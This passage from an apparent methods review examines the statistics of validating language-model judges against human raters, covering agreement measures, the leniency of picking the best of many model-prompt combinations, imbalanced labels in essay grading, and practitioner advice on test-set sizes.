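The judge agreed with the majority on 36 of the 50 pairs, where it did at least as well as nearly everyone. On the other 14, it did at least as well only as the people who had also picked the less popular argument. For ρ to reach 0.841, those people must have made up about 43% of the voters on these pairs. The judge therefore disagreed with the majority mostly where people were almost evenly split.

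Choosing at random would give a ρ of about 0.67 on these pairs. By the same calculation, the average worker did at least as well as the judge on about 77% of ratings, so the judge seems slightly better than a typical worker at picking the argument that most people prefer. But the judge made only 50 choices, regardless of how many people voted on them. If each pair counts as one observation, the margin of error for ρ is about 0.07, more than five times as wide as it would be for 2,880 independent ratings.

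So ρ describes this judge well enough, but it can't settle whether the judge is "interchangeable with a human annotator", which the paper set out to determine. The AltRA-Test could handle ten ratings per person, but it isn't suitable here either, because Krippendorff's alpha among the workers was 0.118, below the minimum of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend. The human study also covers only one of the paper's three judges and one of its five topics, and the paper limits its conclusion to that judge and topic.

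### Picking the best of many judges

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can grade German students' answers in economics and medicine. Each of the eight tasks had 48 to 122 answers, and two to five trained raters graded each answer. The team tried 15 models with many prompts and ran the alt-test at ε = 0.15 for 103 grading criteria. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of those criteria.

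With an average of 56 combinations per criterion, requiring at least one to pass is a lenient test. If all 56 were too poor to deserve a pass, but each had an independent 1% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 43%. The real chance is lower, because the combinations label the same answers and often share a model, so they tend to pass or fail together.

Luck can't explain most of the passes, since 2,423 of the 5,787 combinations tested (42%) passed, and a 1% rate would have produced about 58. The criteria on which only one or two combinations passed are doubtful, but they count the same toward the headline figure of 90 as criteria on which dozens passed.

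Picking the highest-scoring judge also overstates its agreement with people, especially on a small sample. If 56 judges each agreed with people on 70% of answers in the long run, and their errors were independent, the best of them would typically score about 82% on 79 answers, the average sample size for these tasks. On 800 answers, it would score about 74%.

Baumartz and colleagues call their findings "best-case results". In a separate check, they replaced one rater at a time with a model and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha. On 91 of the criteria, at least one replacement left alpha unchanged or raised it, but only 15% of all replacements did so.

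A judge can also pass too easily when the sample is small and one label dominates. One criterion was whether the student made a serious attempt, and the raters said yes in 94% of cases. On seven of the eight tasks, the models labeled every answer a serious attempt. Two of those tasks had 81 answers each, so a judge that always says yes would be wrong on about five in each. At ε = 0.15 it would normally pass, unless the researchers weighted the items as Calderon and colleagues recommend.

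To avoid picking a judge that scored best by chance, researchers usually choose the judge on one set of answers and test only that judge on another. Splitting 79 answers in half would leave about 40 for the test, less than half the number needed to test the company's judge at the same margin. Testing on new answers from the same kind of students would be better. Baumartz and colleagues advise validating a model against human ratings on each task and criterion before using it.

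### Advice from practitioners

Husain and Shankar advise labeling 100 to 200 examples per type of failure and keeping 40 to 90 of them for the final test. They base the total on experience, not on an experiment that compared sample sizes.

It is a sensible number for catching bad judges. If 20 items in a 40-item test set contain the failure, a judge that really catches only half of such failures would catch 16 or more of the 20 less than 1% of the time. The same test is poor at separating good judges from very good ones, since a judge that really catches 80% would catch 18 or more about a fifth of the time. The advice applies to each type of failure separately, so a company that wants to detect five types would need 500 to 1,000 examples, unless some examples can serve for more than one type.
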